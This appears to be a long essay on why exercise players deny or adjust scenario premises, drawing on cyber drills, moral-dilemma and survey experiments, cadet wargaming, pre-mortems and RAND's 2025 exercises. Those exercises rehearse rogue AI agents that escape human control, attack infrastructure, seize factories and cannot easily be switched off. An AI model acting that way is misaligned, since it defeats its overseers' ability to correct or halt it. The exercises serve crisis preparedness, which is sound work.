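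Players may have objected even though the reports don't mention it. Firms join voluntarily, and a utility that told the control cell its defences would have held would not want to see that in a report. The reports are also written to recommend changes in the industry, and an argument in one control room may not lead to any.

The Cyber Storm IX report does contain something like this objection. CISA explains that some organisations had few applications open to the internet "as a result of heightened security measures". The original attack would not have worked against them, so the planners changed the method. The attackers got into some of these organisations through deceptive emails and the rest through "watering hole" attacks, in which hackers plant malicious code on a site that the target's staff visit.

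It also records players relying on help they had not checked, as the hospital manager did with her tankers. Many customers were surprised by how little a cloud provider can see of their data during an incident. Most participants had not studied their service contracts in depth beforehand. One participant described the security checks that applications had to pass, but conceded that "there's still a fundamental need to increase our knowledge".

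CISA placed staff from cloud companies in the control cell to answer calls for help, but received far fewer calls than it expected. It took this as a sign that organisations are slow to contact their providers. But it also said that many had invested in their own response and may not have needed help, that some deal with resellers instead, and that some had not discovered the cloud problem by the time play ended. It acknowledged that an exercise "cannot completely replicate real-world coordination". With so many possible explanations, the low number of calls is weak evidence of how players would behave in a real attack.

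### Playing for points

Direct public evidence that Locked Shields teams game the scoring is hard to find, although the incentive is obvious. If teams lost points only when attackers got in, a team could do very well by disconnecting the power grid's controls, which no real operator could do for long. Organisers therefore have to reward teams for keeping services running too. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in the exercise must maintain essential services under attack.

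A ranking also discourages teams from helping each other, because a team that warns the others of a new attack improves its rivals' scores. In 2025 the organisers introduced a scoring system that rewarded collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). The change may have been a response to teams putting points ahead of cooperation, but the organisers introduce something new every year, so it is weak evidence of that.

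Teams also get time to prepare, which in 2026 was a familiarisation period from 13 to 21 April, before two days of play (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). That is fair, since real defenders know their own networks, but it lets teams prepare for the game as well as for an attack. The organisers added an election system that year (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026), so a returning team could not rely entirely on the previous year's preparations.

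Any exercise that measures improvement faces a similar difficulty. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, in *Train as you fight* (2026), argue that government agencies should repeatedly test the same skills in comparable exercises. In their example, an analyst completes a technical task with 50 per cent accuracy in four hours on the first day, and a similar one with 75 per cent accuracy in three hours on day 25. She may have become a better analyst or just learned what these tasks look like, which is the preconditioning that worried American nuclear regulators. A supervisor could find out by giving her an unfamiliar task. West and Gologorsky also argue that teams don't need an exact replica of their own network to train well. That seems right for teaching skills, but training on a different network doesn't show whether the real one would survive.

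### Ground rules

The easiest remedy is to ask players to accept the scenario before it starts. Under US federal exercise doctrine, organisers of a tabletop exercise give players a situation manual, a short handbook with the scenario, discussion questions and rules. CISA publishes tabletop packages that include such a manual and that other organisations can adapt. In some of them, a cyber attack causes physical damage.

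The standard rules state that the scenario is plausible, that events happen as the manual presents them, and that there are no hidden agendas or trick questions. Players should respond using their current plans and capabilities, and can disagree with one another. Their decisions set no precedent and need not reflect their organisation's final position. The manual also lists the exercise's artificialities so that nobody wastes time pointing them out.

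The rule about precedent may be the most useful because it addresses a reason for denial unrelated to the facts. Under it, an official who agrees during the exercise to shut down a payment system has not committed her agency to doing so. The rule is weaker if her director is in the room or a regulator will read the notes.

The rule that the scenario is plausible is less convincing. If an inject describes an attack on equipment the firm doesn't own, the player knows the manual is wrong, and repeating the rule only amounts to telling him to stop talking.

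The rule about current capabilities can even encourage denial. Organisers include it to stop players from inventing resources, but a player who says his firm's email filter would have caught the message is following the rule, because the filter is a current capability. The ground rules don't cover whether the filter works, so somebody has to decide.

### Planners inside the firm

In GridEx and Cyber Storm, much of that argument takes place in the months before play. Each organisation appoints planners who know its systems, help to write its injects and keep the injects secret from the colleagues who will play.

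PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, asked every organisation participating in GridEx VIII to develop one to three injects by 30 June and arranged individual meetings in July and August to discuss them (PJM, 2025). *2025 NERC GridEx VIII* (Figuli, 2025) set a deadline of 5 September for injects and a freeze on 30 September. Planners from the companies that own power lines and power stations were to walk through the scenario together on 16 October, a month before play.

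If a planner objects in July that his company's substations don't use the equipment in the inject, PJM can change the equipment. An engineer who raises the same objection in November stops the exercise. After the freeze, a change to one company's events could contradict what its neighbours are seeing, since they share a grid.

Cyber Storm IX had five main planning meetings between December 2022 and March 2024. Each lead planner helped define the conditions and outcomes their organisation wanted, and at the last meeting planners looked for gaps in their own part of the scenario. According to CISA (2022), organisations' representatives also help run the event from the control cell. If a player says an attack is impossible, a controller can therefore ask someone from that player's organisation.

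Under this system, insiders may protect their employer by choosing events it will handle well or by leaving out a fault they know about. The Japanese nuclear planners left earthquakes out of their scenarios, so no player had to object, and a utility's planner could likewise leave out a neglected backup system. The organisers can ask each planner which event would worry the firm most and why it isn't in the scenario, but they depend on an honest answer.

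MRO, a regional reliability organisation, says that E-ISAC now offers simpler materials to utilities that lack the staff or time to build their own scenarios and injects. Participation by small and medium utilities rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Utilities that use the standard materials get practice they might otherwise have missed, but they are also more likely to face a scenario event that doesn't fit their systems.

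An older approach was to make the attack too large for any defence to handle. NERC designed GridEx IV, in 2017, to overwhelm even organisations with the most stringent security, according to Daily Energy Insider's *More than 6,000 stakeholders participate in NERC grid security exercise*. This prevents a well-defended firm from sitting out the exercise, but it gives players who find the attack absurdly strong another reason to dismiss it.

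### Assumed breach

Organisers can also run an assumed breach exercise, in which everyone agrees at the outset that the attacker is already inside. Players then work on finding the intruder, limiting the damage and recovering. In a technical test of this kind, organisers give the attackers an ordinary employee's account or a connected laptop and measure how far they get.

At a tabletop, the facilitator can start by stating what the attacker has, for example that he has had a working administrator password since the first of the month. She explains that the exercise won't examine how he got it. She then describes something the players would notice, such as a supplier ringing about a strange invoice, and asks what they would do.

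The premise is easier to accept because it doesn't accuse anyone. An inject that attributes the breach to an unpatched server criticises the person responsible for servers, who is probably in the room, whereas a stolen password could have come from anywhere. Organisers can also point to real cases. In May 2026, CISA warned that hackers working for foreign states had already gained positions inside critical infrastructure (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

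An exercise that assumes a breach doesn't test whether the outer defences work. A firm that used only this method could neglect those defences, and its security team could fairly complain that nobody had tested what it does best. Assumed breach suits exercises about response and recovery, but a firm that wants to know whether attackers can get in needs someone to attempt it.

### "Our backups would restore this"

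Players can still deny what happens next when an exercise starts from an assumed breach. In a hypothetical exercise for a company that supplies groceries to forty supermarkets, the first inject is that criminals have encrypted the servers that handle orders and the warehouse can't print delivery notes. The head of IT says, "Our backups would restore this," and the other managers relax.

He may be right, so the facilitator treats the statement as a plan and asks how it would work, rather than contradicting him or moving on. She asks when his staff last restored something from backup, and he says that in March they restored one server in four hours. He says the ordering system needs 60 servers. Restoring them one after another would take 240 hours, or ten days. His objection that two teams could work in parallel is reasonable, and she accepts five days.

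The other managers now have decisions to make. Fresh food will spoil before the system returns, so the operations director must choose which supermarkets get deliveries from handwritten orders. The finance director must say whether the company can pay its suppliers without the system. The facilitator has not added any bad luck to the scenario, because all the figures came from the head of IT.

She then asks whether the stolen administrator's password would also open the backups, and he doesn't know. She writes the question down for him to answer by a fixed date, rules that the backups are intact for today's exercise, and returns to the deliveries.

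Announcing that the hackers had destroyed the backups would have been quicker, but players tend to see such a ruling as cheating. If it happens every time, they learn that any safeguard they mention will fail, as American engineers learned about repairs in the nuclear drills. Organisers who want to rehearse the loss of backups should write it into the scenario, including how the hackers reached them, and have the company's own planner check it.

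The head of IT might instead have shown that his staff restore the whole system every three months in under six hours. The facilitator should accept that and record it as a strength. She can then turn to harm that a backup can't repair, such as the theft of customers' bank details. Cyber Storm IX likewise made players deal with both exposed data and lost control of their systems.

Real operators will soon have more help with this kind of rehearsal. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, launched in May 2026, asks them to plan for cutting critical systems off from suppliers, telecoms networks and office computers, and to test regularly whether they can restore those systems. In October the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said a tabletop programme on the subject was about to start, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. He also advised firms to work out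 the minimum level of service they must keep up, which would have given the grocery company's managers a starting point.

### Leg-ups

European financial rules address the same objection by requiring tests on real systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Hired testers imitate the methods of real criminals or spies and attack the systems the firm uses every day.

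A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the network do not. Specialists study who might attack the firm and how, and the testers use this to plan an attack, which they carry out over at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets them continue from the next stage. It might open a malicious attachment that the email filter had blocked, or give them an employee's password.

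Players at a tabletop often treat whether an attack would get through and what would happen if it did as one question. The leg-up separates the two. When the filter stops the message, the testers record a success for the firm, then continue the test to find out what would have happened if the message had got through. Even if a player is right that "our filter would have caught it", the exercise can continue.

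A bank could object that the testers would never have reached its payment system without help. The usual answer is that the testers had only a few months and had to obey the law, while a hostile state might spend years and bribe an employee. This justifies continuing the test, but it doesn't show that a real attacker would have got through. The final report has to state which steps the testers completed without help, or managers may conclude either that the bank is defenceless or that the result is artificial.

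Controllers at Millennium Challenge also intervened so that later stages could go ahead, but they restored Blue's fleet and restricted Red, which favoured the side trying out the new concepts. A leg-up instead helps the testers against the firm, so it can't protect the firm's plan from failure. Tabletop organisers can use the same method at no cost. For example, the facilitator can note that the filter worked on Monday, say that an employee opened the same file at home on Tuesday, and ask what the firm does next.

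### CISA's AI exercises

In June 2024 CISA held its first tabletop exercise on artificial intelligence. More than 50 AI experts from governments and companies met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent staff, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

The exercise simulated a cyber attack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked on how companies and governments should share information and whom to contact. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, CISA defined the incidents covered as those that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems and data linked to it, and cause enough disruption to require intervention. Intervention might include switching a system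 off, but the exercise was about responding to an attack, not halting AI. CISA did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies disputed it.

CISA held a second AI exercise in San Francisco that September, about an incident in the financial sector. It used both exercises to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. Since then, official exercises have mostly included AI as one element among others. Locked Shields used "AI-driven narratives" in 2025. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that the US National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise of July 2026 also incorporated AI, but its scenario was an attack on electrical power.

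An AI company has little reason to resist premises like these, because in a cyber attack it is the victim and can accept that hackers have broken in without admitting that its product is dangerous. It could not blame hackers in an exercise about halting a system that works as its makers intended.

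## Experiments on people who change the premises they are given

Reports on exercises rarely record what players privately assumed. Experimenters can find out by choosing what each person reads and asking afterwards what they believed. Psychologists have done this with moral puzzles, and economists with surveys about health and pollution. In both fields, many people based their answers on premises different from the ones they were given.

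### Moral dilemmas with guaranteed outcomes

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can push a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say they would flip the switch, and most say they would not push the man. Psychologists have usually attributed the difference to people's horror of doing harm with their own hands.

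That explanation depends on people believing that the man's body would stop the trolley. Someone who doubts it has a good reason not to push him, even if she would kill one person to save five.

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave 112 people recruited online one of two stories. About half read that they were driving a truck and had to hit either one bystander or a car with five people inside. The others read that a gangster would shoot five hostages unless they pushed an innocent person off a cliff. Of those who read the truck story, 82 per cent judged killing the one person to be the morally better choice, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the hostage story.

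The researchers also asked how likely each outcome was. The first experiment was flawed because the stories said who would die but did not explicitly say that the others would live. A second experiment, with 401 people, stated both, but people still doubted the outcomes. On average they gave the stated deaths a probability of about 77 per cent and the stated survivals about 54 per cent. Using a statistical model, Shou and Song estimated that readers of the truck story gave the five people about a 74 per cent chance of surviving if the bystander died. The figure for the hostage story was about 40 per cent, which seems reasonable, since a gangster may not keep his word.

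These beliefs were correlated with people's choices. In the second experiment, the odds of choosing to kill the one person roughly doubled with each standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of stronger belief that the five would then survive.

People might have given low probabilities to justify a choice they had already made. To test this, Shou and Song asked one group for the probabilities before they chose. They gave another group a third option in which nobody died, and about nine in ten took it, so they had no choice between the original two options to justify. The estimates were similar in every group. This makes it less likely that the low probabilities were excuses, but people who recoil from an act may still come to think, as they read, that it wouldn't work.

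*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018) reports seven studies with 968 people, who substituted their own estimates even when they were told explicitly what an action would lead to. These estimates influenced their moral judgements. Years earlier, Joshua Greene and colleagues had noticed that people who expected an action to turn out worse in real life endorsed it less, and called this habit "unconscious realism".

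Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, extended the work to 18 dilemmas, most of them standard, with 84 people answering all of them. Beliefs about the outcome were associated with moral choices whether or not the story involved hands-on harm. These studies are not exact replications of one another, but together they show that the effect does not depend on one pair of stories.

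Part of the problem may be the word "will". Shou and colleagues found that people were less willing to kill the one person when the text said what "will" happen than when it gave the outcome a probability of "100%". They cite research by Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková, who found that many people use "will" for what they expect, without meaning that it is certain. A player may therefore take the inject "the generators will fail within the hour" as a forecast and hope it is wrong, which is harder to do with "the generators failed at 10:40".

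People given exact probabilities don't always judge a plan by its expected number of deaths, though. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented 1,019 people with plans and stated every probability. One plan would certainly save two people but raise the risk of death for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. People rated the plan 1.55 on a scale from −5 to 5 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent, and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 per cent. The expected number of extra deaths was one each time. They could have believed every figure and cared more about a change that made death certain, so an organiser can't conclude from a surprising decision alone that a player has rejected the premises.

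*When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports that people presented with less believable dilemmas more often kept to the moral rule against doing harm, whatever the promised benefit. They may have discounted the benefit because they doubted it, or they may have felt reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be forcing a choice on them.

In an exercise, a player who doubts the benefit may respond to evidence, while one who feels trapped may respond better if the facilitator admits that the choice is artificial and asks for a decision anyway. If players behave like the participants in these experiments, those who doubt the scenario will tend to fall back on normal procedure, and the organisers may mistake this for a considered decision to follow the plan.

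### Scenario adjustment

Economists have a more practical reason to care about this. Governments need to know how much people value cleaner water or a lower risk of cancer. Since nobody sells these things separately, economists describe a programme in a survey and ask whether people would pay for it. If people answer with a different programme in mind, the government may adopt the wrong policy.

Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, describe three ways people can respond when a survey contradicts what they already believe. They can accept the survey's information, or they can reject the scenario as unrealistic, which often leads them to refuse the programme for reasons unrelated to its value. They can also accept the scenario in general but change a detail to fit their own lives, which Cameron and colleagues call scenario adjustment.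 In the invented town's water exercise, the works manager rejected the scenario, and the hospital manager adjusted it by counting on her tankers.

Adjustment is hard to see because the answer looks normal. Suppose a survey tells a homeowner that her house has a 10 per cent chance of flooding in the next ten years, that a flood would cost her $20,000, and that a new barrier would remove the risk. Her expected loss is $2,000, but she says she would pay at most $400 for the barrier. An economist who thinks she accepted the 10 per cent will conclude that she values protection at only a fifth of her expected loss, perhaps because she is short of money or doesn't worry much about floods.

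In fact her house stands on a slight rise, and she answered as if the risk were 2 per cent. Two per cent of $20,000 is $400, so she offered her full expected loss. If she had believed the survey, she might have offered $2,000.

The $400 fits both explanations, so the economist has to ask her another question, such as how likely she thinks her own house is to flood. With enough respondents, he can work out how much offers change as the gap between the stated and believed risk grows, and then estimate what people would have offered with no gap.

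Cameron and colleagues did this with an internet survey of American adults. Each person considered ten programmes, two at a time, and could turn both down. Each programme was a simple blood test, plus any treatment that followed, to reduce the risk of a particular illness. One, for example, cost $12 a month and cut the chance of getting diabetes at age 77 from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. After each choice, people indicated when the benefits would start "for me", with answers ranging from immediately to never. Cameron and colleagues compared these answers with the delay stated in the scenario for all 15,040 programmes people considered.

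| When the respondent expected benefits to start | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When the scenario said | 4,133 | 27% |
| Sooner | 8,209 | 55% |
| Later | 1,542 | 10% |
| Never | 1,156 | 8% |

Only about a quarter of the answers matched the scenario. Some people had good reasons to answer differently. A man whose relatives had heart attacks at 50 will not easily believe that his own risk starts at 70. People who already had an illness also tended to expect it sooner than the survey said. The longer the stated delay, the more likely people were to shorten it.

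The table probably overstates the problem, because the survey question was ambiguous. It asked when people would begin to "value highly" the reduction in risk. Cameron and colleagues treated the answer as the date when the benefits start, but a person can believe that she would fall ill in 20 years and still value protection now. They concede that the question "may still have been less than ideal".

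For a 45-year-old earning $42,000 a year, the correction raised the implied value of preventing a sudden death from about $4.6 million to $6.1 million if the risk was immediate. If the risk lay 20 years ahead, the correction lowered the value from $2.4 million to below zero, which Cameron and colleagues treat as zero. A value of zero is hard to believe, since people give up smoking to avoid illnesses decades away, so the correction may have gone too far. But even a smaller correction could change whether a health rule appears worth its cost.

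Surveys on public goods have used similar questions. In a 1994 survey, Richard Carson and colleagues asked people about the pollution of the sea off southern California by DDT and PCBs, two toxic chemicals. The researchers asked whether people believed that the chemicals had caused the harm described, and whether they believed that nature would recover in the stated number of years. Those who did not believe the stated time then said whether they thought recovery would take more or less time.

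Cameron and colleagues also discuss whether researchers should correct for adjustment. Researchers who want to predict sales should leave in a shopper's doubts about an advertised benefit, because she will have the same doubts in a real shop. Those who want to know what the benefit is worth to fully informed people should correct for them. Exercise organisers should at least record the adjustments. A hospital manager who assumes during an exercise that tankers will come would probably assume the same in a real emergency, so the organisers can learn something about the hospital's plans from her assumption.

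A facilitator could use the economists' method with little extra work. After the players decide, she can ask each of them to write down, alone, how many tankers they were counting on and when, and then compare the answers with the scenario. Asking before the decision would tell the players what the organisers expect them to notice.

### The cadets who played for points

People taking part in surveys and moral dilemmas answer once, but a study of Swedish cadets followed players over several hours as some of them stopped believing in the game. Those players then did what Anders Frank, a researcher at Sweden's National Defence College, had already named "gamer mode". A player in gamer mode still accepts the game's goals and rules but stops treating it as representing anything real. He moves his units to collect points, without considering what the moves would mean in a war.

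Frank (2011), in *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, describes 81 cadets who spent three days playing the commercial computer war game *The Operational Art of War* in a war science course. In a scenario written for the course, NATO forces advanced towards Monte Cassino in Italy and an opposing force tried to stop them. The cadets played in teams of two or three, with 15-minute turns. Frank recorded more than 440 hours of video and analysed 20 hours in detail, covering 11 cadets in five sessions.

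At the start of one session, a cadet whom Frank calls Larry found that a small enemy reconnaissance unit had wiped out his artillery battalion. He kicked the table and called the game a joke. Twenty minutes later he was talking about the reconnaissance units' "superpowers" and planning to use his own in the same way. By the last turn he and his partner were collecting whatever points were left on the map, and the game awarded them a minor victory. Larry took no pleasure in it, saying that they were only playing for points and that it was ridiculous.

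Larry had a good case. Every time Frank replayed the turn, the battalion was destroyed, and he found that the designers had given the battalion too few troops to protect it. They had not expected anyone to attack with a reconnaissance unit or to fire on the artillery directly. Rubel's staff found a similar fault in the night-time figures for American aircraft. Nobody explained the fault to Larry, and an instructor walking past only remarked on one combat vehicle having cleared the battalion.

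Another team of three cadets lost all its most important units in a single attack but accepted the result. They moved their remaining troops back, and ten minutes later they were still discussing what had gone wrong. They decided that they had been unlucky, that they should have dug in, and that the enemy units had been too close together. This time the result really was a fluke, and Frank could not reproduce it. But the game had warned the cadets that the attack would probably fail, so their lesson was sound.

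Frank borrows three terms from the sociologist Sherry Turkle to describe how people respond to simulations. Simulation resignation means accepting the simulation on its own terms, simulation denial means rejecting its claim to represent the world, and critical challenge means questioning its assumptions and learning from doing so. Larry went from denial to gamer mode. The other team accepted the game and used a shocking result to question their own ideas about war. Cadets who benefited from a surprising result did not ask why it had happened, so organisers who wait for complaints will hear only about errors that put someone at a disadvantage.

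Frank chose sessions in which at least one unit had been destroyed, so the study cannot show how often cadets reject a game's rulings. He found no more than three incidents important enough to change how a team played. But gamer mode itself was common. In a related analysis, it came and went in every session examined, so it seems to be a temporary state rather than a fixed type of player.

An experiment at the Swedish Military Academy, apparently with the same 81 cadets, tested whether points encourage it. About half the cadets played the game with points and the rest played without them. Teams with points played more aggressively and used their units more extensively.

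The points fitted the lesson's objective, so a score can change tactics even when it rewards what the instructors want. This should worry anyone who ranks teams, as Locked Shields does. But the experiment measured only tactics, and did not show that cadets with points learned less or that those without them treated the game as a war. Frank also suspects that the classroom setting and cadets' earlier experience of games play a part, and removing the points would change neither.

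Frank recommends addressing an implausible result when it happens. A discussion at the end of the day can correct the player's understanding, but by then he may have spent hours playing for points. Frank saw instructors explain odd results and things the game left out without players losing respect for the exercise. Players seemed to accept an instructor's authority more readily than the game's. However, the cadets all played at once, and there were too few instructors to do this for everyone.

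### From volunteers to officials

None of these studies involved officials in a national exercise. Online volunteers judged the moral dilemmas, and Cameron's respondents belonged to a commercial survey panel. The cadets, aged 22 to 36, come closest to the players in a real exercise, but they were students and had no war plan of their own to defend.

I think officials would probably change the premises more than online volunteers do. They know enough to give a convincing reason why an event could not happen, and many would be embarrassed if it did. Volunteers doubt that a trolley will stop even though they have no such motive. Officials might instead change the premises less, because a facilitator is watching and can ask what they are assuming.

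The stakes in these studies were also mostly imaginary. Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (February 2026) introduced a version of the trolley problem in which a choice affects how much other participants are paid. Such experiments have real consequences, but far smaller ones than evacuating a city would, and the person choosing does not have to answer to an employer.

### The pre-mortem

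One popular remedy, the pre-mortem, avoids the argument about whether a plan could fail. The leader tells a team that its plan has already failed badly and asks everyone to explain why. Each person writes down reasons alone for a few minutes. They then take turns reading one out until all the reasons are listed, and the team uses the list to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who made the method widely known in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, argues that it lets people who would seem disloyal if they doubted the plan earn credit for finding its weaknesses.

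The idea draws on experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and varied separately whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing the event in the past made little difference, but when it was certain, people gave longer explanations and more often named specific possible causes.

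Klein's article turned this into a claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiments do not support the word "correctly", because they measured the explanations people gave, and a longer list of reasons may contain more wrong ones.

They do suggest keeping the part of the method where the leader says flatly that the plan has failed. Whether she sets the failure last week or next year probably matters less. This fits the finding that people take "100%" more seriously than "will".

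In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the pre-mortem, which Klein had invented, with other methods. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, while others wrote a general critique, listed arguments for and against the plan, or listed only its problems. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan the most, which is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are. The researchers did not test whether it led to better plans.

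In an exercise, a pre-mortem would help most with players like the hospital manager. If the facilitator asks whether the tankers will come, she will defend her contractor, but if the facilitator says that they did not come and asks why, she may remember that the same contractor supplies two other hospitals. She would then be explaining the failure from her own knowledge, and the control cell would not have to invent a cause that she could call unfair. RAND's Day After method, which its researchers used for exercises on rogue AI in 2025, also has players work back from a crisis to what they should have done earlier.

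A pre-mortem is less useful with someone who denies that the event happened. If the facilitator says the town's response to the contaminated water has failed, the works manager can reply that it failed because the laboratory was wrong and the town frightened everyone for nothing. That answer follows the instructions and lets him keep his original opinion. The facilitator can accept his reason, write it down, and ask him for a second one that originated inside the treatment works.

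## RAND's rogue-AI exercises of 2025

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises since the early 1990s in which players respond to a disaster and then work out what could have prevented it. In spring 2025 it used this method to rehearse a crisis in which AI systems escape human control and attack the United States. Players could easily reject such a premise, because no government has faced anything like it on that scale. The players in RAND's four runs did not reject it, as far as the record shows, but they doubted that their own government could switch off the affected machines.

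### The Day After method

Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) describe the original version in *"The Day After..." Study*, a report for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Groups of six to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a decision memo at each of three steps. In "The Day Of", a crisis was building, such as a hostile country threatening to use a nuclear weapon. In "The Day After", someone had used one. In "The Day Before", the players went back months or years and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or reduced the harm.

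The researchers considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. They decided against it because each game might have gone differently, making the players' ideas hard to compare, and because running it would have distracted the staff from observing. Their choice also removed most of the adjudication, since players in a Day After exercise only make recommendations. That left few rulings that a senior officer could overturn, as Ugaki did in the Midway games.

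In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. Over 170 people took part, including senior officials, officers and industry executives. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) explain in *Strategic Information Warfare* that they considered scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, Taiwan, Russia and Mexico, and chose a conflict with Iran in the Gulf because senior players were likely to find it the most credible. As they developed it, they gradually added more and stronger cyber attacks and reduced the conventional fighting, so players met the unfamiliar threat within a familiar kind of war.

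Some players still dismissed the threat. Molander and colleagues ranked players' attitudes from "Not a problem—not now, not ever" to the view that a few clever people could cripple the country. Most groups became more alarmed during play. This is weak evidence that the exercise overcame denial, because the designers admitted that they had deliberately packed the most serious threats they had come across into one short period. That would probably have left players more worried whether or not the danger was real.

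### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's current series of exercises deals with artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs the series, counted 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on the first four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

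Each run lasted two hours. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each player represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had called the meeting.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck the United States. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

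The second turn is set a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents, programs that act without waiting for human instructions, carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, so their motives are unknown. The players review their first recommendations and make new ones.

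### How the design limits argument

The players start after the damage is done. Someone who believes that driverless cars are well protected can say so, but in the game people have already died in Los Angeles and the president is waiting for advice.

An expert briefs the players at the start of each turn and answers questions, so a player with a doubt can raise it and get a quick answer. The works manager in the invented town, by contrast, took up forty minutes of everyone's time. The facilitator's role also helps, because a National Security Advisor can plausibly tell a committee to move on without stepping outside the story.

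The near date also rules out some objections. Players are told to look only 12 to 18 months ahead and to assume that technology and politics have changed little and that today's weaknesses remain, so they can't claim that engineers will have secured the power grid by then. RAND justifies the date differently, on the grounds that AI is improving quickly and people want to know what a crisis might look like soon. But the near date also means that AI agents must become able to seize factories around the world while almost everything else stays the same. A sceptic could fairly call that too fast, and the scenario's own outline places the attack even sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026.

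The most disputable premise, that a rogue AI is behind the attack, comes last. In the first turn, a rogue AI is only one suspect, along with China and terrorists. By the time the expert confirms it, the players have spent much of the session dealing with the attack. An official who would have dismissed the idea of a rogue AI at the start has by then accepted the attack's effects and only has to accept a new cause. The 1995 designers had used the Gulf war in much the same way.

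The organisers write both turns in advance, so the agents spread whatever the players recommend in the first turn. A group that advised isolating suspect data centres at once would learn a week later that the AI was everywhere, with no ruling on why its advice had failed. American nuclear engineers came to expect from such scenarios that repairs would never work. RAND's players are less likely to form that expectation, since RAND used different players for each run.

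A two-hour session with a dozen people gives each about ten minutes to speak, and less once briefings are counted. This discourages long disputes about plausibility, but it also makes it easy for a player who privately thinks the scenario is absurd to get through the session without saying so.

### Whom to blame

Players' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought had attacked. Smith and colleagues describe three incompatible responses.

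| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | the enemy |
| Terrorists | build a broad international coalition | a member they would want |
| A rogue AI | lock down networks quickly across borders | a partner they would need at once |

The United States could not easily prepare to fight China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for help against an AI. Players in every run therefore suggested that the government invest in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

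They also looked for "no-regret" responses, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Any facilitator whose players disagree about a premise could likewise ask them to decide first on the steps they would take under every version of events.

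Uncertainty sometimes made players cautious, but not knowing whether more attacks would follow pushed them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

### Whether anyone could switch the machines off

The machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled equipment such as robots, vehicles and pumps. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States government could shut them down on a wide scale, and they did not know which were most vulnerable. The government would need cooperation from the companies that make, sell and run them, and many of the robots may have come from abroad.

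When players tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They wanted something more detailed, because the list covers whole sectors and can't be used to choose which pumping station to disconnect first.

In two runs, the facilitators asked players to look back at what the government could have done beforehand. Players considered shutdown switches, but worried about security, civil rights and the number of companies that would have to install them. Some suggested building the switches into the hardware, presumably because an AI that had taken over the software could ignore a command to stop.

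Yet players in all four runs also tried to shut down suspect machines and isolate critical infrastructure from attack. They asked for a plan to do this without catastrophic harm to the people who depend on those systems, and for estimates of the wider economic and social damage.

By the second turn, players wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to organise any response.

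The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### Denial or sound objection

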